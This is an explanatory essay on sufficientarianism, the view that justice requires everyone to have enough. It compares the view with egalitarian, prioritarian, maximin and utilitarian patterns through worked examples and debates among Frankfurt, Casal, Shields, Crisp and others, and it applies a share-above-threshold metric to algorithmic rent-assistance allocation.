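# Sufficientarianism and the share of people above a threshold as a test of just decisions

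## What a theory of fair distribution has to settle

Sufficientarianism is the view that the first or only requirement of justice is that everyone has enough. "Enough" means a threshold level of some good, such as income, health or welfare, below which nobody should fall. The view is a theory of distributive justice, the part of moral and political philosophy about how the benefits and burdens of life in a society should be shared among its members. Gosseries (2011), in *Sufficientarianism*, distinguishes the sufficientarian aim from removing inequality as such and from making the position of the least well off as good as possible. Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known modern statement in 1987.

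Almost every change in tax, schooling, industry or health policy alters who gets what. A government that leaves its rules alone has therefore also taken a position on distribution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* points out. Economics alone cannot determine what that position should be. Economists can estimate that raising interest rates will hold down both inflation and employment, but whether the central bank should raise them depends on a partly moral judgement about how much inflation, employment and growth each matter. Principles of distributive justice are attempts to state such judgements in general form.

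### The good, the recipients and the pattern

A theory of fair distribution has to specify which good it covers, who the recipients are, and what pattern their shares should form. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, separate the pattern from the other two questions. "Equality" on its own names only a pattern. It becomes a theory of justice when someone adds what should be equal and between whom, so two egalitarians could easily disagree about a budget if one wants equal wages and the other wants equal health.

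Candidates for the good include income, wealth, jobs, opportunities, welfare and capabilities (what a person is really able to do or be). Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, uses "distributable good" as a neutral name for whichever of these a theorist picks. The theorist also needs a scale for measuring the good, which is difficult to find. Suppose a government gave everyone four oranges, six apples and a bicycle. People who prefer apples would swap with people who prefer oranges, and both would be better off than they were with equal bundles. A theory therefore needs a common measure of value instead of identical bundles. Most people use money, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls an imperfect index, especially when the goods include things like opportunity.

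People can also receive the same amount of a resource but benefit from it differently. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, set this difference aside by assuming that a given amount is worth the same to everybody. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, measures benefits directly instead, so a rise from 99 to 100 on his scale is as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10. Money is different because an extra hundred pounds usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one.

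The recipients are usually individual people, but they can also be groups. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most of the later debate, illustrated one of his principles with the average prospects of whole social classes. Writers on automated decisions often apply the patterns to groups too. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes sufficientarianism as the goal of bringing all groups above a certain level, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to each group's expected utility, which is roughly its average. A group can have a high average while some of its members have very little, so applying the threshold to groups can give different results from applying it to individuals.

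A theory that compares individuals must also settle which individuals to compare, and over what stretch of time. Parfit imagines a divided world whose two halves do not know of each other, one at a level of 100 and the other at 200, and asks whether that inequality is bad. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to say yes, and perhaps also to think it bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. The stretch of time matters because a person can be badly off this year but well off over a whole life. Some egalitarians want equal wealth at a starting point and accept whatever follows from people's choices, while others want equal incomes in every period.

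### Five patterns

Egalitarians believe it is bad in itself, or unjust, for some people to have less than others. Strict egalitarians want everyone to have the same amount.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They care about how badly off a person is, regardless of what other people have. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

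Maximin is the rule that the worst-off position should be as good as possible. Rawls's difference principle, the best-known application, permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A priority view becomes maximin if it gives infinite weight to whoever is worst off.

Utilitarians want the greatest total. They add up the benefits, and equal benefits count equally whoever receives them.

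Sufficientarians want everyone to reach the threshold.

An observer can tell whether everyone is equal by looking only at the levels people actually have, and can tell whether everyone has enough by comparing those levels with the threshold. To tell whether the worst-off person is as well off as possible, the observer must also know what other distributions were available. For this reason, Hertweck and colleagues group maximin, prioritarianism and utilitarianism together as theories on which people should maximize some quantity.

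Some philosophers deny that justice depends only on the pattern of a distribution. Robert Nozick argued that most goods already belong to particular people, so judging a distribution requires knowing how it came about. Others hold that people should get what they deserve. Parfit sets both objections aside by considering cases in which nobody has a prior claim to the goods and nobody deserves more than anyone else, as in the example below.

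### Three people and two distributions

Comparing the patterns requires a number for how well each person fares under a decision, in whatever good is at issue. This number is called utility and written *u*. The word comes from economics and can suggest happiness, but the number can equally stand for health, education or income. Parfit uses such numbers throughout, but warns that they look more precise than the facts behind them.

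The threshold, *t*, is the level of *u* at which a person counts as having enough. Here it is 10. A person's shortfall is the distance from their level up to the threshold, or zero if they already have enough:

shortfall = max(0, *t* − *u*)

Suppose a town can bring about either of two distributions among Rosa, Sam and Tom.

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 8 |
| Sam | 10 | 19 |
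| Tom | 25 | 19 |
| Total | 45 | 46 |
| Lowest level | 10 | 8 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 15 | 11 |
| Sum of shortfalls | 0 | 2 |

A utilitarian chooses B because its total is one unit larger. An egalitarian who cares only about equality also chooses B, which is less unequal whether one measures the gap between top and bottom, the variance or the Gini coefficient (a common index of income inequality). A follower of maximin chooses A because the worst-off person has 10 in A and 8 in B. A sufficientarian also chooses A because all three people have enough there, while Rosa is 2 units short in B.

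What a prioritarian chooses depends on how much extra weight low levels get. Moving from A to B, Sam gains 9 units, Tom loses 6 and Rosa loses 2. Suppose that each unit between 10 and 19 counts as one, and each unit above 19 counts as a half. Sam's gain then counts for 9 and Tom's loss for 3, which leaves 6 in favour of B. Rosa's loss cancels this exactly if each of her two units counts for 3. With a heavier weight than that on Rosa's units, A is better, and with a lighter one B is. Parfit leaves the weight to judgement. (The steps at 10 and 19 only keep the arithmetic short; prioritarians need no threshold.)

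Maximin and sufficientarianism agree here partly because of where the threshold is. At a lower threshold of 8, everyone has enough in both distributions, so a sufficientarian who cares only about the threshold has no reason to prefer either, while a follower of maximin still prefers A. At a threshold of 12, neither distribution gives everyone enough, and the sufficientarian needs another rule to rank them.

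For some purposes all that matters is which side of the threshold a person is on. One can then replace the level *u* with a yes-or-no value, *v*:

*v* = 1 if *u* ≥ *t*, and *v* = 0 if *u* < *t*

In distribution A, the values for Rosa, Sam and Tom are 1, 1 and 1. In B, they are 0, 1 and 1. Rosa's value in B is 0 because her level of 8 is below the threshold of 10. It would also be 0 if her level were 1, even though her shortfall would then be 9 units instead of 2.

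The sign in the formula determines whether a person exactly at the threshold has enough. Timmer counts such a person as having enough, so a level of 10 is sufficient. Hertweck and colleagues use *u* > *t*, which would give Rosa and Sam a 0 in distribution A and leave Tom as the only person with enough. The choice hardly matters when levels are finely graded and few people are exactly at the threshold, but it matters a good deal when many are, as might happen if a programme raises incomes only to the threshold. The examples that follow use Timmer's convention.

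### A rent-support programme

A town of three can settle its distribution by looking at each person, but larger bodies mostly use rules. A decision system is a procedure, automated or not, that allocates benefits or burdens to many people by rule. In the usual setting, as Kuppler and colleagues describe it, a public agency has a fixed amount of some resource, which may not be enough to meet every client's needs, and whatever one client receives is unavailable to the others. The agency adopts a rule of the form "give this amount to a client if and only if the client has this attribute". Often the agency has to predict the attribute, such as whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in six months.

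For example, a city's rent-support programme might have 1,000 applicants and money for 300 grants. Staff or a computer model scores each applicant's risk of losing their home in the coming year, based on things like arrears and past evictions, and the city gives grants to the 300 with the highest scores. The score is a prediction made before the decision, while the utility *u* measures how the applicant actually fares afterwards, say as income left after rent, in units such that 10 will cover food, heating and other necessities. Some applicants would have reached 10 without a grant, and some will not reach it even with one.

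Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has worked on a real programme much like this. Tenants there who received an eviction notice could phone a helpline, join a waiting list and have their request considered in order of arrival. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built models that score every tenant facing eviction, whether or not the tenant has asked for help. The models then pick the 100 at highest risk of homelessness, because the county could help 100 tenants each month. In tests on past records, about 20 of every 100 people picked by the best models went on to use homelessness services within a year, compared with about 2 of every 100 picked at random and about 3 picked by a rough imitation of the waiting list. With a simple rule that put the most recently homeless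 first, the figure was about 15.

In February 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services extended the idea by starting a pilot that scores people who call its 2-1-1 hotline, so that help with rent can arrive before a landlord files for eviction. It expects to evaluate the pilot in spring 2027 and to have results from a separate field trial that autumn.

A city's ideal of justice affects which rule it should use. Kuppler and colleagues show this for programmes that support jobseekers, and their reasoning extends easily to rent grants. A sufficientarian city would direct its grants to applicants who would otherwise fall below the threshold. A prioritarian city would rank applicants by hardship and start with the worst off, with no threshold above which hardship stops counting. An egalitarian city would use the grants to narrow the differences between applicants.

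But an ideal is not much help in judging how the programme has done. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants end the year below 10 under one scoring rule, and 400 do under another. "Everyone has enough" is false in both cases. A programme director with only that ideal to go by would have no grounds for choosing the first rule over the second, or for concluding that this year went worse than last. Perfect success is also unrealistic. The money runs out, and even with the best of the Allegheny models, about 80 of every 100 people picked out did not turn up in the homelessness system, while many who did were missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no society has ever fitted one of the proposed principles exactly, and none will.

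Hertweck and colleagues therefore distinguish a criterion, which a distribution either meets or fails, from a metric, which measures how far the distribution is from meeting it. For the aim that everyone should have enough, they suggest using the share of people above the threshold as the metric. In the imagined city, that share is 95 per cent under the first rule and 60 per cent under the second. A city can also use the metric to set an approximate criterion by deciding in advance how good the number has to be. An applicant or a councillor who wants to challenge the results needs a stated standard to judge them against. Erin Dalton, who directs the Allegheny department, argues in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that an explicit tool lets people question decisions more closely than they could when funding sometimes depended on case conferences, phone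 calls and who was advocating for whom.

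## Why enough for everyone is a different aim from equality

Moving money from people with plenty to people with too little narrows the gap between the two groups and lifts some of the poorer people to the threshold. Egalitarians and sufficientarians therefore often support the same policies, but for different reasons. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that narrowing the gap has no value in itself. He was objecting to economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable for its own sake for everyone to have the same income and wealth.

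### Frankfurt's argument

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. What troubles people about poverty is that the poor have too little, not that they have less than somebody else.
2. A person can have less than others and still have plenty. In a famine, everyone can have the same and still have too little.
3. How much a person needs depends on that person's own life and aims. Looking at what others have does not reveal it, and distracts from working it out.
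4. So what matters morally is that each person has enough. Equality matters only where it helps to bring about something else.

Frankfurt began with how people react to inequality. Few are disturbed by the gap between the well-to-do and the very rich, although in money terms it is usually far larger than the gap between a poor household and a comfortable one. If people objected to inequality itself, the larger gap should disturb them more.

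Frankfurt's point about distraction is partly practical. A woman who wonders whether she earns enough can look up what her colleagues earn, but she will still have to ask what she wants to do with her life and what that costs. Frankfurt also takes "enough" to mean more than barely getting by. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes his definition that a person has enough money if he is content, or if it is reasonable for him to be content, with having no more than he has.

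In 1987 Frankfurt wrote that differences in money would be "of no moral consequence" once nobody had too little. He republished the essay, slightly revised, in *On Inequality* (2015), where he changed this phrase to "of no special or deliberate concern". The later wording is milder and fits better with his view that equality can be useful as a means. Deveaux (2017) explains in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* that Frankfurt accepts that a society may have to reduce extreme inequalities to bring people up to the threshold or to protect its democracy.

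Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, complains that most of this attacks a straw man. Egalitarians grant that inequality of money does not matter in itself. They object to some people's lives going worse than others' through no fault or choice of their own, which Temkin regards as a kind of unfairness. The complaint seems right, at least in that Frankfurt's argument about money does not settle whether unequal lives are bad. A sufficientarian who wants to reject equality altogether also has to argue that inequality of welfare does not matter in itself.

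### Ten people and forty units

Frankfurt also gave an example in which equal shares are disastrous. Ten people need some resource, such as food or medicine. Each needs five units to survive, and there are only 40 units. (The threshold here is therefore 5, not 10.)

| | Four units for each person | Five units for eight people, none for two |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 0 | 8 |
| Smallest holding | 4 | 0 |
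| Gap between largest and smallest holding | 0 | 5 |
| Sum of shortfalls | 10 | 10 |

Everyone dies if the units are divided equally, while the unequal division saves eight people. A follower of maximin who looked only at the number of units would also choose the equal division, because the smallest holding under it is four units, compared with none under the unequal one.

Frankfurt used the case against the common argument that equal incomes should produce the most benefit because extra money usually does more for the poor. That argument works only if each unit is worth less to its owner than the one before. Here a person needs five units to survive, so the fifth is worth more than any of the first four.

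The example depends on survival being all or nothing. The sum of shortfalls is 10 under both divisions, so only the number of people who reach five favours the unequal one. If the good were living space, and four rooms were nearly as useful as five, it would look callous to leave two people with no rooms so that eight could have a fifth.

Almost any egalitarian would also save the eight. Frankfurt's case refutes the view that equal holdings matter more than anything else, but not the view that equality has some weight. An egalitarian could even ask the ten to draw lots, giving each a four-in-five chance of living. The threshold alone gives no reason to prefer a lottery to letting the strongest eight take what they need.

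### Levelling down

A more general objection, which Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection, applies to anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, however little weight they give it. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) illustrates it with two groups of equal size. In the first outcome, everyone in one group has a welfare level of 99 and everyone in the other group has 100. In the second outcome, everyone has 9. An egalitarian must count the second outcome as better in one respect because it is equal, although everyone is far worse off.

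Sufficientarians avoid the levelling-down objection to equality. If the threshold is 10 and everyone falls to 9, nobody has enough. If everyone fell to 50 instead, they would all still have enough, but nobody would have gained, so a sufficientarian would have no reason to welcome the change.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. Temkin accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world in which everyone is, because it is unfair that some are born blind and others are not. But he does not think it would be better to blind the sighted, because welfare matters too, and here it matters much more. He adds that pursuing justice, freedom or utility exclusively would also have terrible implications.

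Parfit (2012) thinks this reply does not address the objection, which is to the theory's claim about which facts make an outcome better. That claim can be implausible even when the theory reaches the right overall verdict. The dispute then depends on whether an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone.

Crisp says that a feature of an outcome cannot count in its favour if it makes people worse off and benefits no one, unless they deserve to be worse off. Temkin asks why desert should be the only exception, and why fairness should not be one too. Most people think it bad for vicious people to fare better than saints, even if the saints lose nothing by it, so they already accept one value that goes beyond what is good for particular people. He imagines that a few people find rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else dies just as they would have anyway.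 A child who has to die when her friend does not could reasonably say that it isn't fair.

The berries example is hard to dismiss. Crisp suspects that the sense of unfairness grew out of envy, which people then extended to others through sympathy. But Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, points out that a judgement can have an unattractive origin and still be correct.

Vandamme's objection to the egalitarian reply is more practical. If equality is only one value among several, a government can know what equality requires and still not know what to do. Some egalitarians answer this by including the limits in the principle itself. For example, *The ideal of equal health revisited* proposes that everyone should have equal health except where that is possible only by making someone less healthy, or where medicine cannot yet do better, and a health ministry could act on that. Levelling down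 is therefore a reason to prefer sufficiency to a simple principle of equality, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to a principle that makes room for other values.

### Priority without a threshold

Prioritarians also avoid levelling down, since they do not care about comparisons, but they can still favour more equal outcomes. *Utility, Equality and Priority* (2005) describes a choice Parfit posed about his divided world: half the people at 100 and half at 200, or everyone at 145. The second option has the lower average, 145 instead of 150. An egalitarian may prefer it for its equality. A prioritarian may prefer it because the 45 units the worse-off half gain matter more than the 55 the others lose. A sufficientarian whose threshold is 100 or lower has no reason to prefer it, since everyone has enough either way. That sufficientarian needs to explain why priority for the worse off should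 ever stop.

Crisp tries to explain this by testing versions of the priority view. The simplest version gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. Suppose that person is in pain, with a welfare level of 8.9, and a thousand others are in nearly as much pain, at 9.1. On this view, we should give the worst-off person a chocolate, which raises them to 9, rather than relieve the pain of the thousand and raise them all to 100. Crisp finds this almost as absurd as levelling down.

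Most prioritarians therefore use weights. In Crisp's illustration, a rise from level 1 to 2 counts for 100, a rise from 2 to 3 counts for 99, and so on down to 1 for a rise from 100 to 101. Suppose 10 people are at level 1 and 15,000 are at level 98. One option relieves the pain of the 10 and raises each of them to 51. Each gain counts for 100 + 99 + … + 51 = 3,775, so the total is 37,750. The other option gives each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them to 99. Each gain counts for only 3, but the total is 45,000, so this option ranks higher. It would do so with any number of recipients above 12,583. Steeper weights would raise that number, but as long as a small gain to a comfortable person counts for something, enough such gains will outweigh the relief of severe pain.

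A prioritarian might respond by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are better off. Crisp challenges this response with his Beverly Hills case, in which you can give fine wine either to 10 Rich people, who would rise from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, who would rise from 90 to 92. By the weights above, the wine for the Rich is worth 410 (Crisp's figure of 390 is a slip). If numbers count for little enough among the Super-rich, the 10 Rich come first, which seems silly to Crisp. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour the Rich just because they are worse off, so he thinks priority disappears above some level.

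Crisp explains why priority disappears above the threshold by imagining an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's position and feels compassion for those who are badly off. She may wish the Rich well, but she feels no compassion for them because they have enough. Crisp therefore gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold. Among those people, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger it is.

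This has an awkward result, which Crisp accepts. With a threshold of 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100, even though the person at 24 still does not have enough.

Prioritarians can also use one of Crisp's replies against him. Numbers count below his threshold, so he faces a version of the chocolate problem when the choice is between rescuing one person from torture and curing the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold. Crisp answers that his principle can give the size of a benefit enough weight to put the torture victim first. But a prioritarian could also give extra weight to large benefits, and so put the relief of severe pain ahead of the chocolates without needing a threshold. The chocolate case looks more like a problem about adding up small benefits than a reason to think that priority stops at a threshold.

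Crisp also claims that nothing favours the Rich over the Super-rich. Temkin suspects that readers agree because they are thinking of money. An actor on $1 million a film and an actress on $20 million may well be equally well off in every way that matters. To avoid this confusion, he imagines being the father of two sisters, Andrea and Becky. Both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is a little better in every respect, and she finds a $20 bill on her weekly walk, which Becky never does. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it.

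Many people would do the same, and a prioritarian can explain this by saying that Becky is worse off. Temkin notes that this only restates the principle Crisp was questioning, and he prefers to say that Becky's bad luck is unfair. The two explanations have different implications once other people are considered. If everyone else is much better off than the sisters, an egalitarian has more reason to help Becky than if everyone else is worse off. For a prioritarian, the reason is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on how Becky's life goes. On Crisp's view, there is no such reason in either case.

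Crisp could dismiss a $20 bill as a trivial benefit, but the feeling that Becky should have it would remain. In *Prioritarianism*, Adler and Holtug defend priority for the worse off against Crisp's challenge and others, basing their argument on how outcomes affect the people in them. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes a compromise in which the priority people receive shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach the threshold.

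### When inequality itself does harm

Someone unconvinced by Temkin's fairness examples might still worry about how inequality affects people. Deveaux collects evidence that rich countries with wide income gaps have more heart disease, obesity and violent crime, and less trust between citizens. Frankfurt could recommend ending poverty if poverty caused all of these problems, but health also improves with income across the whole scale, including among people who have enough money by most standards.

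The best evidence comes from the first Whitehall study, which began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 British civil servants. Men in the lowest grades had three times the rate of heart disease of men in the highest, although all of them earned well above the poverty line. Smoking, obesity and similar factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. The researchers attributed the lower grades' poorer health largely to stress and a lack of control over their work.

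The evidence about whole countries is weaker. Critics said the countries in the best-known work linking inequality to lower life expectancy were chosen to fit its conclusion, and unequal countries may do worse because more of their people are poor. The Whitehall results do not have that problem, but they concern rank at work, which is not quite the same as a gap in income.

A sufficientarian can answer that these people have enough money but lack enough of something else. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue that much of the reasoning behind distributive equality is compatible with sufficiency. They define freedom from duress as freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life. A clerk whose low rank at work is slowly making him ill plausibly lacks this freedom, whatever his salary.

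Political power is harder to assess without comparing people. If rich donors double their spending on elections, a poor voter loses influence even though nobody has taken anything from her. A sufficientarian can say she no longer has enough influence, and can support limits on donations or wealth, but how much influence is enough depends on how much others have. Frankfurt's claim that comparison distracts people from what they need is therefore doubtful for power, and probably for status as well. Trust is a further problem because it belongs to a whole society. A sufficientarian would have to count living among people one can trust as part of having enough.

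Nielsen's *Health sufficientarianism and health inequality* (2026) gives the sufficientarian answer for health in detail. *Why health inequality is not good enough*, Nielsen's summary of the argument, compares Mildred, who comes from a well-educated family in an affluent neighbourhood, with Meagan, who comes from a low-income family in a much worse one. Their health prospects differ because of social conditions, and Nielsen agrees that this is a major injustice. Still, Mildred may fall ill while Meagan stays well. The statistics show that people in Meagan's social position run a higher risk of falling below good enough health, and Nielsen locates the injustice in that risk.

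Separate thresholds for income and health deal well with the Whitehall evidence. The civil servants were above any plausible income threshold, but a man among them with heart disease may well be below a health threshold. His salary does not count against the claim that he lacks enough.

Nielsen's answer may not capture everything people object to in unequal health. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, half in Mildred's neighbourhood and half in Meagan's. The risk of serious illness is 5 per cent in Mildred's and 15 per cent in Meagan's, so about 100 people fall ill. In a second town of the same size, everyone's risk is 10 per cent, so about 100 people fall ill there too. If the only thing wrong is that people fall below good enough health, the towns are equally unjust, but most people who worry about social inequality in health would think the first town worse.

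Nielsen could set a limit on risk itself, so that nobody should face more than 10 per cent. Meagan would then lack enough security in the first town, while everyone in the second would have enough. If the risks in the first town fell to 2 per cent and 9 per cent, everyone there would be within the limit, but Meagan's neighbours would still be more than four times as likely to fall seriously ill as Mildred's. A sufficientarian can point to Mildred's 2 per cent as evidence that much of the remaining illness is preventable, which is a good reason to spend money in Meagan's neighbourhood. But that evidence does not explain why 2 and 9 per cent would be worse than 5.5 per cent for everyone, since about 55 people would fall ill either way.

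## What is owed above the threshold, and how much priority those below it have

Even if every resident of a town is within the limit on risk, Meagan's neighbours may fall ill four times as often as Mildred's. Whether a sufficientarian can call that unjust depends on which claims the sufficientarian accepts. In "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), the political philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians often make together, and most later writers use her terms.

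The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis, in Casal's words (quoted by Deveaux), is the "rejection of egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning at least above some critical threshold". Among people who have enough, no further rule governs who should get what. Frankfurt held both theses. Few philosophers reject the positive thesis entirely, and an egalitarian can accept it as one concern among several, so most of the dispute is about the negative thesis.

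### Dividing a surplus

The indifference objection to the negative thesis is that the thesis would permit any division of a surplus, however arbitrary. Casal imagines a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation of guest rooms, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Every patient still has enough, so by the negative thesis there is no injustice, but the decision seems plainly unfair.

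The objection applies to burdens too. Most people think the richest should give the most after a tsunami. If billionaires and people with slightly more than enough could both pay and still have enough, the negative thesis gives no reason to ask the billionaires first. Nor does it give a reason to prefer progressive taxes to regressive ones when everyone would have enough under either.

Some sufficientarians reply that large inequalities usually leave somebody without enough of something, such as contentment or freedom. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, points out that this reply works only if it is true of every troubling inequality above the threshold. It probably isn't true in the hospital, where the other patients may never hear about the films.

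Robert Huseby, who defends a threshold of reasonable contentment, responds to cases of discrimination by arguing that the act is wrong because it is disrespectful, whether or not the victim has enough. To test this, Knight imagines the two best-off people who have ever lived, one at 999 and the other at 1,000. The first has less only because of racial discrimination by someone who is now dead. If we have one unit to give away, it seems better to give it to the victim, although nobody is now acting wrongly. A sufficientarian could call the unit compensation for a past wrong, and so not a matter of distribution. But that answer does not apply to the hospital case, where nobody has been wronged in the past.

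A sufficientarian can also take no position on inequalities above the threshold. Vandamme calls this agnosticism and distinguishes it from indifference, which is Frankfurt's attitude. Agnostics are confident that deprivation is unjust but don't judge whether inequalities above the threshold are. They avoid the objection, but their theory of justice is incomplete.

### A shift instead of a stop

Liam Shields proposed the main repair in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), which replaces the negative thesis with the argument that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. His later statement of this shift thesis refers to a discontinuity in the "rate of change of the marginal weight" of those reasons, where marginal weight is how much one more unit for a person matters. For an ordinary prioritarian, this weight declines smoothly as the person becomes better off, whereas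 for Shields its rate of change shifts abruptly at the threshold. With a threshold of 10, for example, a unit might count for 30 at level 0 and lose 1 with each level, so that it counts for 20 at level 10. It might then lose 5 with each level, counting for only 5 at level 13.

Benefits above the threshold still matter on this view, so Shields can criticize the hospital. He does not specify which rule should govern benefits above the threshold, and the shift thesis is compatible with equality, priority for the worse off, or maximizing the total benefit.

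The shift could come about in two ways. First, a reason could be fully satisfied. A starving man has an urgent claim to food, which is gone once he has eaten enough, though there may be other reasons to benefit him, such as fairness. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, draws this as two lines on a graph, one for a strong reason that ends at the threshold and one for a weaker reason that continues beyond it. Second, a single reason, to benefit people according to how badly off they are, could change in weight at the threshold relative to other reasons. On a graph, this is one line with a bend in it.

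Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, calls the bent line "kinky" prioritarianism and prefers the idea of a satisfied reason. She objects that, on the bent line, feeding a starving man and giving a comfortable one more pleasure are the same kind of benefit with different weights, which leaves out what is distinctive about starvation. She adds that the bend may be unnecessary, because if extra money does little for people whose needs are met, a prioritarian who measures welfare will already give that money less weight. This second point is a good argument against thresholds of money, but it does not rule out a bend in the importance of welfare itself.

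Nielsen complains that the shift thesis gives up too much. Suppose that lifting people to the threshold is only one weighty reason among several. With a threshold of 2, the claims of a very responsible person at level 3 could then outweigh those of a careless person at 1.5, which Nielsen thinks a sufficientarian should not accept. If Shields instead gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, his view becomes hard to tell apart from an egalitarianism like Temkin's with several values in it. It would also commit him to a ranking he wants to avoid. In Shields's own example there are six people and a threshold of 5:

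| Distribution | Levels |
|---|---|
| A | Five people at 1,000, one at 3 |
| B | All six at 5 |
| C | One person at 280, four at 5, one at 4 |

Anyone who gives absolute priority to reaching the threshold must choose B. A prioritarian who uses ordinary weights ranks A first, C second and B last, and Shields agrees.

Nielsen defends choosing B. Even if the last person in A also had 5, so that A was better than B for five people and worse for nobody, Nielsen would see nothing wrong with a principle that did not prefer A, because the numbers are misleading. If 5 stands for a stable income, good health, decent housing and good schools for one's children, it is hard to imagine a life with 200 times as much welfare.

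That seems right about 1,000, but the objection would be just as strong if the five people were at 7, and Casal's hospital example has no numbers. To answer the objection, Nielsen needs the stronger claim that nothing above the threshold improves a life in a way that matters for justice.

### Timmer's three claims

Nielsen assumes that someone who gives sufficiency only some weight is not really a sufficientarian. Timmer disagrees, and defines the view by three claims instead of Casal's theses:

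1. The continuum claim: at least two of the ranges that matter for justice are on the same scale, such as too little money and enough money.
2. The priority claim: we have non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others. "Non-instrumental" means that these reasons do not depend on promoting something else, such as equality.
3. The deficiency claim: the lower a range is on the scale, the more priority it has.

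Prioritarians reject the priority claim because they weight a benefit by the person's exact level, not by the range it falls in. Rawls accepts it, since he puts basic liberties ahead of opportunities and opportunities ahead of resources, but he rejects the continuum claim because these are different goods. Temkin counts as a sufficientarian because he gives special weight to great suffering and need. Timmer accepts this result and says that Temkin gives sufficiency only a small role.

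On this definition a sufficientarian can adopt any rule for people above the threshold, including no rule, so the indifference objection applies only to some versions of the view. Timmer makes a similar reply to Casal's complaint that people "plummet" from absolute priority to none when they reach the threshold. Something similar happens in Rawls's theory, where people whose liberties are secure lose priority to those whose liberties are not. The comparison is a weak defence, because liberty and income are different things, while someone at 9.99 and someone at 10.01 are in almost the same condition.

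### Absolute priority and its costs

Priority for people below the threshold can be lexical or weighted. With lexical priority, no gain above the threshold can outweigh a loss below it, however many people share the gain. The term comes from dictionaries, which sort words by first letter and use the second only to break ties. With weighted priority, a benefit below the threshold counts for more, but a large enough benefit above the threshold can still outweigh it.

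Most sufficientarians, including Crisp and Huseby, favour lexical priority. Knight thinks this is excessive, even if the threshold matters. Knight criticises a moderate view that aims first for everyone to have enough, or as close to enough as possible, and may then be guided by equality or priority. Knight describes four choices, with a threshold of 100.

| What lexical priority overrides | First distribution | Second distribution |
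|---|---|---|
| Size of advantage | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of beneficiaries | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard-working half at 200, idle half at 99 | Hard-working half at 100, idle half at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

Lexical priority favours the second distribution every time.

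In the top row, one person loses 100 units so that another can gain one. Crisp could say that one unit is trivial, since he gives absolute priority only to non-trivial benefits. Knight replies that a tiny increase in a benefit's size would then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing everything above the threshold. Theories with a separate threshold for each capability have this problem more often, because a tiny shortfall in any one capability would take precedence.

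With more people, the total loss grows but the verdict stays the same, even if billions of people lose 100 units each. Defenders of lexical priority usually answer with an example from T. M. Scanlon, in which a man in a television transmitter room is suffering electric shocks and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for millions of viewers. Most people would rescue him. Knight responds with the example of an airport that can either repair a shabby terminal safely or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks the airport may build it, and suspects that we feel differently about the transmitter room partly because we can picture the victim. But each construction worker runs a small risk, while the person at 99 is certain to fall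 short, so someone could reasonably accept the new terminal and still put that person first.

Knight's third case concerns two groups with the same abilities. One works hard in socially useful jobs, and the other lounges around by choice or even burns down its own houses. Knight supposes that the first group deserves 200 and the second 90. Lexical priority still gives the idle group twice as much as the hard-working one, so that nobody is at 99. Huseby allows responsibility to decide only between people who are equally badly off, which would not change this result. A sufficientarian could help only those who are not to blame for their shortfall, but would then have to abandon people who ruin their own lives, and would no longer give sufficiency priority over everything else.

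The last case is Knight's own. The totals are almost the same, 499 and 500, but in the second distribution one person has three times as much as each of the others. Adding a fair rule for people above the threshold does not help, because lexical priority settles the choice before the added rule applies. The shift thesis therefore answers this objection only if people below the threshold have something weaker than lexical priority.

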